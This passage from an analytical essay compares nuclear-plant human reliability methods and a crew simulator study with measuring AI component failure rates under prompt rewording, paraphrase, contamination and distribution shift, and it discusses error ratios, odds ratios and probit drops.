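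Dougherty made an exception for one plant's first emergency procedure, a memorised set of checks that follows every reactor shutdown. He called it "essentially contextless" and accepted standard methods for it. More accurately, its context hardly varies, and a base rate is most useful in such cases. He expected more trouble with the long procedure for several simultaneous faults, because its fixed order of priorities often won't suit the situation.

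### Contexts that force errors

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), a method published by the NRC, puts much of this objection into practice. Its users search for error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and performance-shaping factors that make an unsafe act likely. They ask what would have to be true for a competent crew to stop the pumps, and then how likely that situation is.

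Experts using ATHEANA still estimate a probability. Forester and colleagues describe a team in which a former trainer gave estimates such as two failures in a thousand simulator sessions of the same type. That is a failure rate under stated conditions, even if he recalled it from memory. ATHEANA therefore replaces one base rate with several conditional rates, and its users need a good expert for each.

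### Error as a judgement after the event

Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, make a wider criticism of the word "error" itself. They trace it to a Latin word for straying, which implies that someone has decided what the correct path was. They argue that systems only function, and that stakeholders judge whether the outcome is a success or a failure. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, likewise call errors "socially defined events", since people may disagree about whether an action was reasonable or a failure.

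A 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shows how hard it can be to judge whether an act is an error. The plant had lost all the water feeding its steam generators. The procedure called for cooling the reactor by releasing its coolant into the containment building, which would have meant a large cleanup and a long shutdown. The shift supervisor held off because a colleague had almost started another pump, and the pump worked. The plant's owner later changed the procedure to match what the crew had done, while the NRC kept the plant shut for 14 months. Dougherty calls the delay an unsafe act but not an error.

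Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, contrasts an "old view", in which human error causes accidents, with a "new view", in which it is a symptom of problems elsewhere in the system. Read and colleagues give an early example from the Second World War, when B-17 bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps, because the two switches were identical and side by side. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one switch and a wedge to the other, and these errors virtually disappeared.

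Hollnagel's Safety-II goes further, holding that people constantly adjust their work to the conditions, and that the same adjustments usually succeed and occasionally fail. Analysts who study only the failures may therefore recommend banning an adjustment that keeps the plant running. This is a good reason to study successes too, but it doesn't rule out an error probability. If an adjustment fails 5 times in 100, analysts can count those failures even if they have the same cause as the successes.

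### Replies to the critics

One reply is that a nominal value does have a context, the average of ordinary conditions. But that average depends on how often each condition occurs, which few tables state. The reply also doesn't fit HEART, whose nominal values assume perfect conditions.

Another reply is that rough numbers can still rank design options. Adhikari and colleagues severely criticize current methods, but they think human reliability analysis is arguably most useful for helping designers find and roughly rank the places where people may fail. They worry more about using it to estimate a total failure probability, for example to license a plant, because people trust the models too much.

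Risk analysts also reply that their event trees need some error probability for each human action. Leaving an action out amounts to assuming it always succeeds, which is usually worse than using a poor estimate. This is a good reason to include an estimate, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is correct.

### Predictions compared with real crews

The International HRA Empirical Study tested many of these claims. According to Boring, Forester and colleagues, it differed from earlier benchmarks in its emphasis on comparing methods with data rather than with one another.

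Fourteen licensed crews, all from the same plant, worked through easier and harder versions of two accidents in the HAMMLAB simulator, a steam-generator tube rupture and a complete loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the probabilities of 15 defined failures, using methods that included SPAR-H, HEART, CREAM and ATHEANA. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance hadn't seen the predictions.

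The harder versions kept the same tasks but changed the conditions:

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator in time | Ordinary rupture | 1 of 14 |
| | Broken steam line as well, and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Gauges correct | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
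| Deal with a faulty relief valve within five minutes | Fault easy to notice | 0 of 7 |
| | Leak not yet clear from the instruments | 7 of 7 |

Simulator problems reduced the feedwater runs from 14 to 10. The crews also had only three members, fewer than at their own plant, and used unfamiliar computer screens, so the rates may not apply to a real control room. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because staffing and screens were the same for both.

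Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each failure, the analysts' predictions differed by up to a factor of about 100 for the tube rupture and slightly more than 10 for the feedwater scenarios. Many predictions were too low for the hardest tasks. One team predicted a failure probability of 0.02 for the harder version of isolating the steam generator, which half the crews failed to do in time. Another predicted 0.025 for the valve leak that every crew missed.

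The teams were too pessimistic about recovery. All seven crews that started emergency cooling too late still started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams assumed that a first failure makes a second more likely, and their probabilities for the second were too high. They gave too little weight to the new information a crew receives as an accident develops.

No method was consistently the most accurate, and none gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low. Forester and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't rely on any of them, including SPAR-H, to give a safely pessimistic first estimate.

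### Differences between analysts

With few exceptions, only one team used each method, so the study couldn't cleanly separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Two teams did rely mainly on ASEP, a shortened version of THERP. In the tube-rupture scenarios, both assumed that the crews had nothing left to diagnose once they were following the emergency procedures. In the feedwater scenarios, one team included diagnosis in its analysis and identified many of the factors that later troubled the crews. The other left it out and analyzed two situations the same way, even though only one had misleading gauges.

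The first team had gone beyond ASEP's guidance and had already seen the tube-rupture results, so some of its improvement may have come from experience. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* attributes such discrepancies to unclear guidance, which makes the quality of an analysis depend largely on the analyst's knowledge. A later American study assigned several teams to the same method to measure these differences. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both studies.

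### How the objection and the replies fare

The crew results support Dougherty on the importance of context. Crews failed to isolate a ruptured steam generator 1 time in 14 with good instruments and 7 times in 14 without them, so it makes little sense to ask for their failure rate without specifying the condition of the instruments. The average rate under "ordinary conditions" also depends on the plant. It is 7.6% where instruments fail in 1% of ruptures and 11.4% where they fail in 10%.

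Rare contexts matter most when the task is otherwise easy. Dougherty thought that accidents with failed instruments were too infrequent to matter much to a risk analysis. He is roughly right for the rates above, since instrument failures in 1% of ruptures would account for only 7% of the crews' failures. But if crews failed only 1 time in 1,000 with good instruments and still half the time without them, the same 1% of ruptures would account for 83% of the failures.

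The results don't support the stronger claim that multipliers can never account for missing context. SPAR-H has a multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading displays, and applying it to the nominal diagnosis error probability of 0.01 gives 0.5, which matches the crews' error rate when the radiation readings were missing. That match could be luck, and the right multiplier is easy to choose after seeing the result. Some teams predicted the right difficulties but didn't raise their error probabilities to reflect them.

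Methods built around context, such as ATHEANA, produced better descriptions of how crews might fail. These often matched what crews later did, but the methods' probabilities weren't necessarily more accurate. ATHEANA's estimates generally matched the results poorly for the tube rupture. They matched very closely for the feedwater scenarios, after the team had used the earlier results to adjust them. The critics seem to have been right about how to analyse a task, but not to have found a more reliable way to get a probability from the analysis.

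The evidence is mixed on whether rough numbers can rank options. The teams' combined predictions put the four hardest tube-rupture tasks in the right order, but individual teams often got the order wrong, and some gave very different tasks probabilities within a factor of 10 of each other. One analyst's ranking is therefore a less reliable guide for a designer than the combined result suggests.

The scoring also shows how much the failure count depends on the definition of failure. Every crew eventually isolated the ruptured generator, so "failure" meant taking too long. In the ordinary version, a limit two minutes shorter would have raised the count from 1 to 5 of 14 crews. Two of the three crews that started emergency cooling in time with faulty gauges did so by accident, because their earlier actions had raised the pressure enough to trigger a different rule. Someone has to choose the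 definition, even if choosing it in advance prevents hindsight from changing the count.

### The reference condition for an AI component

Human error probabilities are hard to estimate largely because nobody can run enough crews. After seeing no failures among 14 crews, Forester and colleagues could say only that the true probability was probably between 0.0001 and 0.13. An engineer can hold an AI component's model version, prompt, tools and settings constant and run it thousands of times. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.001 with 95% confidence. The objection that no such probability exists therefore doesn't apply to an AI component under a fixed setup, provided the engineer also states the tasks and the criterion for failure.

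Repeating one task 3,000 times measures the failure rate on that task only. The engineer needs a sample of tasks that resembles the component's real work, but an unusual input missing from the sample can still cause failure nearly every time. Dougherty's point about the misleading gauge also applies to an agent that receives a false reading from a tool and acts sensibly on it. The resulting failure rate may be a poor guide to the rate under other false readings.

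An AI component also has no natural "nominal" condition. The engineer has to choose one. In this invented example, a component answers questions about contracts, and the engineer has measured its failure rate under four conditions:

| Document | Prompt | Failure rate | Multiplier if the first row is nominal | Multiplier if the last row is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Detailed | 2% | 1 | 0.083 |
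| Short | Brief | 4% | 2 | 0.17 |
| Long | Detailed | 6% | 3 | 0.25 |
| Long | Brief | 24% | 12 | 1 |

Changing the reference condition changes every multiplier, although the component and its four failure rates stay the same. The component looks fragile under the first set of multipliers, while under the second it looks as if conditions can only lower its failure rate. SPAR-H's table depends on a similar choice. Its developers used THERP's 30-minute value as the nominal one for diagnosis. If they had used the 20-minute value, every numerical multiplier for available time would be a tenth as large.

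The choice of reference also affects predictions when the engineer hasn't measured every combination. If the first row is the reference, a brief prompt doubles the failure rate and a long document triples it, so multiplying gives 12% for both together, half the true rate. If the last row is the reference, a detailed prompt multiplies the rate by 0.25 and a short document by 0.17, which gives 1% for the first row, again half the true rate. Because the two conditions interact, multiplying gives the wrong rate for the combination that differs from the reference in both.

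A sensible reference is the condition the component will meet most often in use, since the least accurate predictions will then tend to be for rarer conditions. Anyone publishing multipliers would also need to give the failure rate at the reference condition, because without it a reader can't tell whether a multiplier of 3 means a rise from 2% to 6% or from 20% to 60%.

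## Prompt wording and error rates

A prompt is both a procedure and an interface for an AI component. Its content contains the instructions, and its layout affects how reliably the model identifies them. SPAR-H rates procedures and interfaces on separate scales, but neither scale covers the way two prompts with the same instructions can lead to different failure rates.

These changes to a prompt have different human counterparts (the examples are invented):

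| Change | Example | Nearest human factor |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | "Total the invoices" becomes "add up the invoices" | Style of the procedure |
| New format | A colon becomes a dash | Interface layout |
| Irrelevant text | Notes about an office party come before the invoices | HEART's low signal-to-noise ratio |
| Urgency, stakes or emotion | "My job depends on this" | Stress |
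| Missing instructions | Nothing says which currency to use | Incomplete procedure |

### Early studies of format and paraphrase

The best-known study of prompt format is by Sclar and colleagues. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), their method, FormatSpread, changes only details that shouldn't matter, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that they found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on prompts that included a few worked examples. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more worked examples and training in following instructions. The 76-point difference is the largest they found, so it isn't a good estimate of the effect of a typical format change.

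Mizrahi and colleagues tested prompt paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes a similar result from 2022, in which the best order for a prompt's worked examples often differed between models.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), by contrast, found that paraphrasing left the ranking of models mostly unchanged. The difference may arise because the study gave each question its own paraphrases and mixed them at random, so the effects of good and bad wordings would partly cancel out. Rewording one instruction that applies to every question shifts all the results together.

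An AI component can face both situations. The developer's standing instructions are the same on every run, while users phrase each request differently.

### Testing agents with reworded tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording prompts affects agents' performance. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They argue that average accuracy does not capture much of what matters in use, and propose twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

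Consistency metrics compare an agent's repeated runs under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in 4 runs out of 5 scores 0.36. Other metrics compare the agent's actions and costs across runs.

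Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run, even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token sampling wherever the model allowed it. Tests of prompt rewording must distinguish its effect from this variation between runs.

Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change. For prompts, the formula is

prompt robustness = min(accuracy with paraphrases / original accuracy, 1)

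The score can't exceed 1, so an agent that does better with paraphrases gets the same score as one that does equally well.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They took the 165 questions in GAIA's validation split, which require web browsing, reading files or running code. The agent's answer has to match the reference answer apart from minor formatting. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

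GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task, with instructions to imitate how people type, including abbreviations, typos, sentence fragments and self-corrections, while keeping all the information. On τ-bench, the simulated customer kept the same style in later messages.

These paraphrases may not always preserve the difficulty of the task. One original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase of it mentions France and Paris, which gives away the first part of the answer. The researchers describe a filter for leftover formatting and very short paraphrases, but they describe no check that the paraphrases preserved the meaning. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from lost or added information.

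### The drops as error ratios and odds ratios

The Princeton research group's online *Benchmark* page lists the GAIA scores, and its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives one of the τ-bench results. Multiplying the original accuracy by the prompt robustness score gives the accuracy with paraphrased prompts, and comparing the two accuracies shows how much failures increased.

| Agent and benchmark | Original accuracy | With paraphrases | Robustness score | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
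|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 24.2% | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 57.1% | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 32.2% | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 69.7% | 0.88 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 8.5% | 0.66 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 52.6% | 0.87 | 1.19 | 1.37 |

GPT-5.2's failure rate on τ-bench rises from 39.7% to 47.4%, an error ratio of 1.19. Its odds of failure rise from 0.66 to 0.90, an odds ratio of 1.37.

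Error ratios can mislead when a model already fails often. Claude 3 Haiku lost a third of its successes on GAIA, but its error ratio is only 1.05 because it was already failing 87% of the time. Its odds ratio is close to those of much stronger models.

Whether newer models are steadier also depends on the measure. Rabanser and colleagues report modest improvements in the latest models, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have clearly higher robustness scores than their predecessors. Their odds ratios are somewhat lower, which also indicates improvement. But their error ratios are higher, because they started with fewer failures and each additional failure is a larger proportional increase. A risk analyst who multiplies a baseline error rate would need a larger multiplier for Gemini 3.5 Flash than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the newer model's error rate rose by fewer percentage points.

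Across the 15 agents on GAIA, the error ratio ranges from 1.00 to 1.50 and the odds ratio from 1.00 to 1.95. Ten of the odds ratios lie between about 1.45 and 1.95, so an odds ratio of about 1.5 for carelessly typed requests would fit many of these agents on this benchmark.

Robustness scores from GAIA would not carry over well to τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest robustness score of all 15 agents on GAIA, but Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a perfect 1.000. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 the same score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the task's structure limits the effect of rewording. An airline request leads to only a few valid sequences of actions, however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

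The τ-bench results are also much less certain. The published percentages are consistent with 78 runs per condition, or three runs of each task, although the paper describes five. With 78 runs, GPT-5.2 would have dropped from 47 successes to 41. Judging by GPT-5.2's consistency score, two sets of runs with identical prompts would typically differ by three or four successes, so a difference of six could be chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash's drop of almost 10 points on GAIA, where there were over six times as many tasks, is much harder to explain by chance.

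The results suggest that the paraphrases made the tasks harder overall, though the size of the effect is less clear. If the paraphrases were as likely to help as to hurt, about half the agents should have reached the maximum score of 1. Only one of the 15 did on GAIA, and only one of 13 did in an earlier edition of the results, Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The agents all faced the same tasks, so these aren't independent tests.

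Changes to format and tool interfaces hurt agents' performance on GAIA less than rewording did. No agent's score fell below 0.91 under these changes, which included lower-case text, different date formats and an added "please" and "thank you".

### Failures that come from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, question whether models are as sensitive to wording as the early studies suggested. They tested seven models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers.

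Log-likelihood scoring selects the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text, rather than using the answer the model would write. A small change in format can alter those probabilities. Rigid matching marks a correct answer wrong if it uses a synonym or an unexpected form. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed.

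This could explain part of the drop on GAIA, which also requires answers to match a reference. If a paraphrase makes a request to give the answer in thousands less clear, an agent may find the right number and still fail. On τ-bench, scoring depends only on the database, and the agents' losses were generally smaller. The smaller losses fit both this explanation and the one about task structure. Rescoring the saved GAIA answers more leniently could help separate the two.

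Strict scoring makes sense when another program has to read the component's output, because an answer in the wrong format is then a real failure. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) measures accuracy separately from parseability, which is whether software can read the answer. The study tested four models on seven tasks with five ways of requesting the output format, for a total of 140,000 answers. It padded the prompts to the same number of characters so that length wouldn't confuse the comparison. Sensitivity to format still differed sharply between models.

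### Familiar wording as a reference condition

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that most models did worse on paraphrased questions than on the originals. But accuracy did not differ consistently across the five paraphrases, and it averaged 54% on both the first and the last. Some of the drop may therefore come from the original wording being unusually easy.

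*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered science questions less accurately when the questions were paraphrased. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised the original questions from their training data. The drop in accuracy alone can't prove this, because the paraphrasing software may have made the questions less clear.

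An AI component that answers new customer requests will not have memorised any version of them. If memorisation causes the drop, and the engineer measured the nominal rate on ordinary requests, applying the benchmark's odds ratio to new requests would overestimate their failure rate. The engineer should instead measure the nominal rate over a sample of real wordings and treat the differences between wordings as variation around that rate.

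### Random variation and directional effects

A directional factor raises or lowers the average failure rate. Random variation leaves the average unchanged but makes the failure rate for a particular wording harder to predict. Both can produce large differences in an experiment, but only a directional factor should have a multiplier other than 1.

Suppose an AI component fails 10% of the time on average over many equally clear wordings of its prompt, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between wordings. An engineer who runs one average wording 3,000 times can estimate its failure rate to within about 1 point. But a new wording could easily fail anywhere from 2% to 18% of the time, and more runs of the old one wouldn't narrow this range. Running ten wordings 300 times each would estimate the average less precisely, to within about 3 points, but would also show how much the wordings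 differ.

How this variation affects risk depends on who writes the prompt. If thousands of users each phrase requests in their own way, the good and bad wordings average out and the component fails about 10% of the time. If a developer chooses one standing instruction, its wording affects every run, and the component might fail 15% of the time until someone changes it.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends describing correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings. Average accuracy can hide very different behaviour. One model might answer half the questions correctly under every wording and the other half under none, while another answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both are 50% accurate, but rephrasing a question and comparing the answers could help only with the second model.

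Rabanser and colleagues' robustness metric is capped at 1, which can make random variation look like a drop in accuracy. If a rewording raised accuracy by 10% for half the agents and lowered it by 10% for the rest, their average robustness score would be 0.95. An uncapped ratio would average 1.00, correctly indicating no overall effect.

### Missing instructions, irrelevant text and urgency

An incomplete instruction has a more predictable effect than a rewording, because the agent lacks information it needs. Suppose a request leaves out a necessary detail, and the agent can't ask for it but guesses correctly half the time. This would halve the agent's success rate, whether from 98% to 49% or from 60% to 30%.

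The error ratio is 25.5 for the stronger agent and 1.75 for the weaker one, and the odds ratios are 51 and 3.5. The success ratio is 0.5 for both agents, because the missing detail adds a separate way to fail. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score is also a ratio of successes, so it is a sensible choice for measuring this kind of change.

The 0.5 applies only if the missing detail is necessary and the agent can't recover it. An agent that can ask the customer, as on τ-bench, may perform just as well without it. SPAR-H has a similar rule for procedures operators don't need. Classifying instructions by whether they omit a necessary detail and whether the agent can get it would probably be more useful than a general rating such as "poor".

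Irrelevant text is harder to classify because it also makes the prompt longer. A fair test would compare it with relevant text of the same length. Without such a test, HEART's maximum multiplier of 10 for a low signal-to-noise ratio can't be applied to AI systems, because it is based on people searching for information under different limits.

Prompts that express urgency, high stakes or emotion resemble stress, but an engineer can separate their effect from that of time pressure more cleanly than a SPAR-H analyst can. A crew told to hurry usually has less time, but a model can be told to hurry and given the same reasoning budget as before, so that any change in its failure rate comes from the wording. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write paraphrases that imitate hasty typing, with abbreviations such as "pls", but they didn't ask it to add claims of urgency, so their results don't provide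 a stress multiplier.

A short phrase can shift performance in one direction. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* mentions the finding that adding "let's think step by step" markedly improved performance on various reasoning tasks. The phrase changes how the model works on the problem, so it may help newer models less if they already reason at length before answering.

### Wording against the three tests

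The effect of rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is not stable enough to carry over from one task or model to another. The odds ratios on GAIA are fairly similar for many agents, but on τ-bench the same style of rewording had no measured effect on some of those agents. For clear and equivalent wordings, the best multiplier is 1 with a wider interval. Careless typing may justify a multiplier above 1, measured on the component's own tasks. Omitted details are the best candidate for a multiplier that shifts the error rate in a consistent direction, though their effect depends on whether the agent can recover them.

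An engineer can separate the effect of wording from most other conditions by changing only the text and holding the model, tools and task constant. The scoring method must also stay constant. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact template, the model's settings, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their results. Without these details, another engineer couldn't tell whether a published multiplier reflects the wording or the scoring method.

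Developers know their own standing instructions before a run and can estimate the mix of users' wordings from past requests. Predicting which equivalent wording will fail is harder. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which even strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, which were often unpredictable. Developers can still check a request for a missing date or currency before the agent starts, and ask the user for it.

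## Inputs unlike the training data

Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier in HEART (×17), and the other methods for estimating human error also assign a higher error probability when training is poor. The closest AI counterpart is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those its developers trained or tested it on.

### Three ways inputs can change

Suppose an AI component classifies insurance claims as honest or fraudulent. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't, as when customers start sending phone photos instead of scanned forms. Under label shift, the classes become more or less common, but the examples within each class look the same. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines both. The relation between input and answer can also change, for example when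 a new rule makes a previously valid claim invalid. This resembles HEART's "technique unlearning", where an operator has to drop an old method for an opposing one.

Engineers can calculate the effect of label shift without a new experiment. If a component misses 20% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it fails 1.4% of the time when 2% of claims are fraudulent and 2.9% of the time when 10% are. For a component that misses 5% and wrongly flags 2%, the failure rate rises from 2.1% to 2.3%. The same shift multiplies the first component's failure rate by 2.1 and the second's by 1.1.

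For covariate shift, engineers can reweight old test results so that kinds of input that have become more common count for more. This only works if the old test set included some inputs like the new ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without new answers commonly assume that the relation between input and answer hasn't changed. If it has, reweighting gives a precise estimate of how the model would perform under the old relation, rather than how it performs now.

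### One shift, many image classifiers

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using new images from the same sources and the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, though the ranking of models hardly changed. The ratios and the last column below are calculated from the paper's accuracies.

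| Model and benchmark | Original error rate | New error rate | Error ratio | Odds ratio | Probit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 15.1% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| Random features, CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| PNASNet, ImageNet | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
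| Fisher vectors, ImageNet | 64.9% | 75.9% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.32 |

The probit transform converts an accuracy into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3.1. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

On this scale, the new CIFAR-10 images lowered all three models' scores by almost the same amount, even though their error ratios range from 1.9 to 2.8. If a drop of 0.45 applied to every model, an error rate of 0.1% would rise to 0.4% (×4), 10% would rise to 20% (×2), and 40% would rise to 58% (×1.4). A multiplier measured on a less accurate model would therefore be too low for a more accurate one.

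Recht and colleagues say that robustness improves with accuracy, because more accurate models lost fewer percentage points. On CIFAR-10, PyramidNet lost 2.9 points and the random-features model lost 12.5. PyramidNet looks more fragile when the two are compared by error ratio, but the probit drop suggests that the shift was about equally hard on both.

The drop in accuracy seems to come from harder images in the new test sets rather than overuse of the old ones. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest new images, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test set.

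### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity in other shifts, using more than 3,000 trained models. For many shifts, they found a straight line:

probit(new accuracy) = a × probit(original accuracy) + b

The line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite images taken in later years. Changing a model's design, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. An engineer who has fitted a and b on some models can therefore predict how well a new model will do under the same shift.

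The log-odds scale works about as well as the probit scale. On the log-odds scale, a line with a slope of 1 means that the shift multiplies every model's odds of failure by the same number. A stable odds ratio is a special case of this finding. It is a fair approximation for the rebuilt test sets, though a stable multiplier for the error rate is not.

In Miller and colleagues' simplified explanation, two classes of data each form a bell-shaped cloud, and a classifier draws a straight boundary between them. The probit of its accuracy is the distance from the boundary to the centre of either cloud, divided by the cloud's spread. If a shift shrinks this distance to 0.7 of its old value, every classifier's probit shrinks by the same factor. An error rate of 2.3% would then rise to 8.1% (×3.5), and one of 16% would rise to 24% (×1.5). The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction. In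 data with very many dimensions, that direction is almost certainly nearly parallel to the boundary, so the push hardly affects accuracy.

This explains why the points could form a line, but it doesn't explain the line's position. In the simplified model, the drop is proportional to the original probit, but on CIFAR-10 it was about 0.45 for both strong and weak models.

### Where the line breaks

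In the most worrying exception, Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Among models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Models with the same nominal error rate of 5% therefore had multipliers from 1 to 10.

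Small differences in the shift also affect how well models' accuracy on familiar data predicts their accuracy on new data. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line fitted across models explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy images. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images, the line explained 93%. It would be hard to guess in advance which kind of noise a worn camera would add.

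*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data combines wrong labels with irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can do worse on new data. For language tasks, the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that plotting performance on new data against performance on familiar data can give a straight line, a bent line or a V-shape, depending on the task, model size and training time.

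Pretraining, or training on a broad collection of data before any specific task, can also move a model to a different line. In the study by Miller and colleagues, it did so for wildlife photos but not for satellite images. Developers pretrain nearly all language models on collections so broad that it's often unclear what counts as the original distribution.

### Fresh test questions

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, so a model may do better on them than on equally hard new ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models' scores on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, which had been online for some time, with their scores on the 2025 problems. It used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the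 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 scores, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

An inflated score makes the nominal error rate look lower than it is. If a model would fail 30% of new problems but scores 15 points higher on published ones, its measured error rate on the published problems is 15%, half the true one. Scores on new tests can be inflated too, since Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online.

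In an extreme case, *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. The model then got 74% of fresh questions right. Its error rate therefore rose from zero to 26%, an increase that can't be expressed as a finite multiplier or odds ratio. Before this training, the model had also done worse on the fresh questions (53% correct, against 62.5% on the public ones), so memorisation accounts for only about 16 of the 26 percentage points.

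Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found that the ranking of 47 older open models hardly changed when newly written questions replaced published ones (a correlation of 0.97). This is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but an analyst needs the error rate itself. They also found that models with no known leak scored 21 points lower on rewritten questions from one benchmark, HellaSwag, because the rewriting had made the questions harder. So, as with Navarro Carranza's paraphrases, the drop alone doesn't prove memorisation.

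### Altered problems and new domains

Familiarity can cause errors as well as prevent them. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models solved well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse when the puzzles were slightly changed. Many of the errors came from recalling the familiar puzzle instead of solving the changed one. Operators make a similar mistake when they treat a new fault as one they have seen before. HEART's unfamiliarity condition doesn't clearly cover this mistake, because the situation looks familiar.

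*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives a language model's accuracy before and after ten changes to its inputs. Six of them, converted to error rates, are:

| Task | Change | Error rate before | After | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out who received an object | Another language | 2% | 17% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Recall facts | Another language | 10% | 14% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
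| Recall facts | Different worked examples | 10% | 22% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Compare a price with a range | Another currency format | 4% | 9% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Exam questions | Other symbols for the options | 35% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Exam questions | An added distractor | 35% | 45% | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A change of language has an odds ratio of 10 on one task and 1.5 on another. Odds ratios already allow for differences in the baseline, so those differences can't explain the gap. "Another language" is therefore too broad a category for a table of multipliers. Dougherty similarly criticized "misleading display" as too broad a category in human error data.

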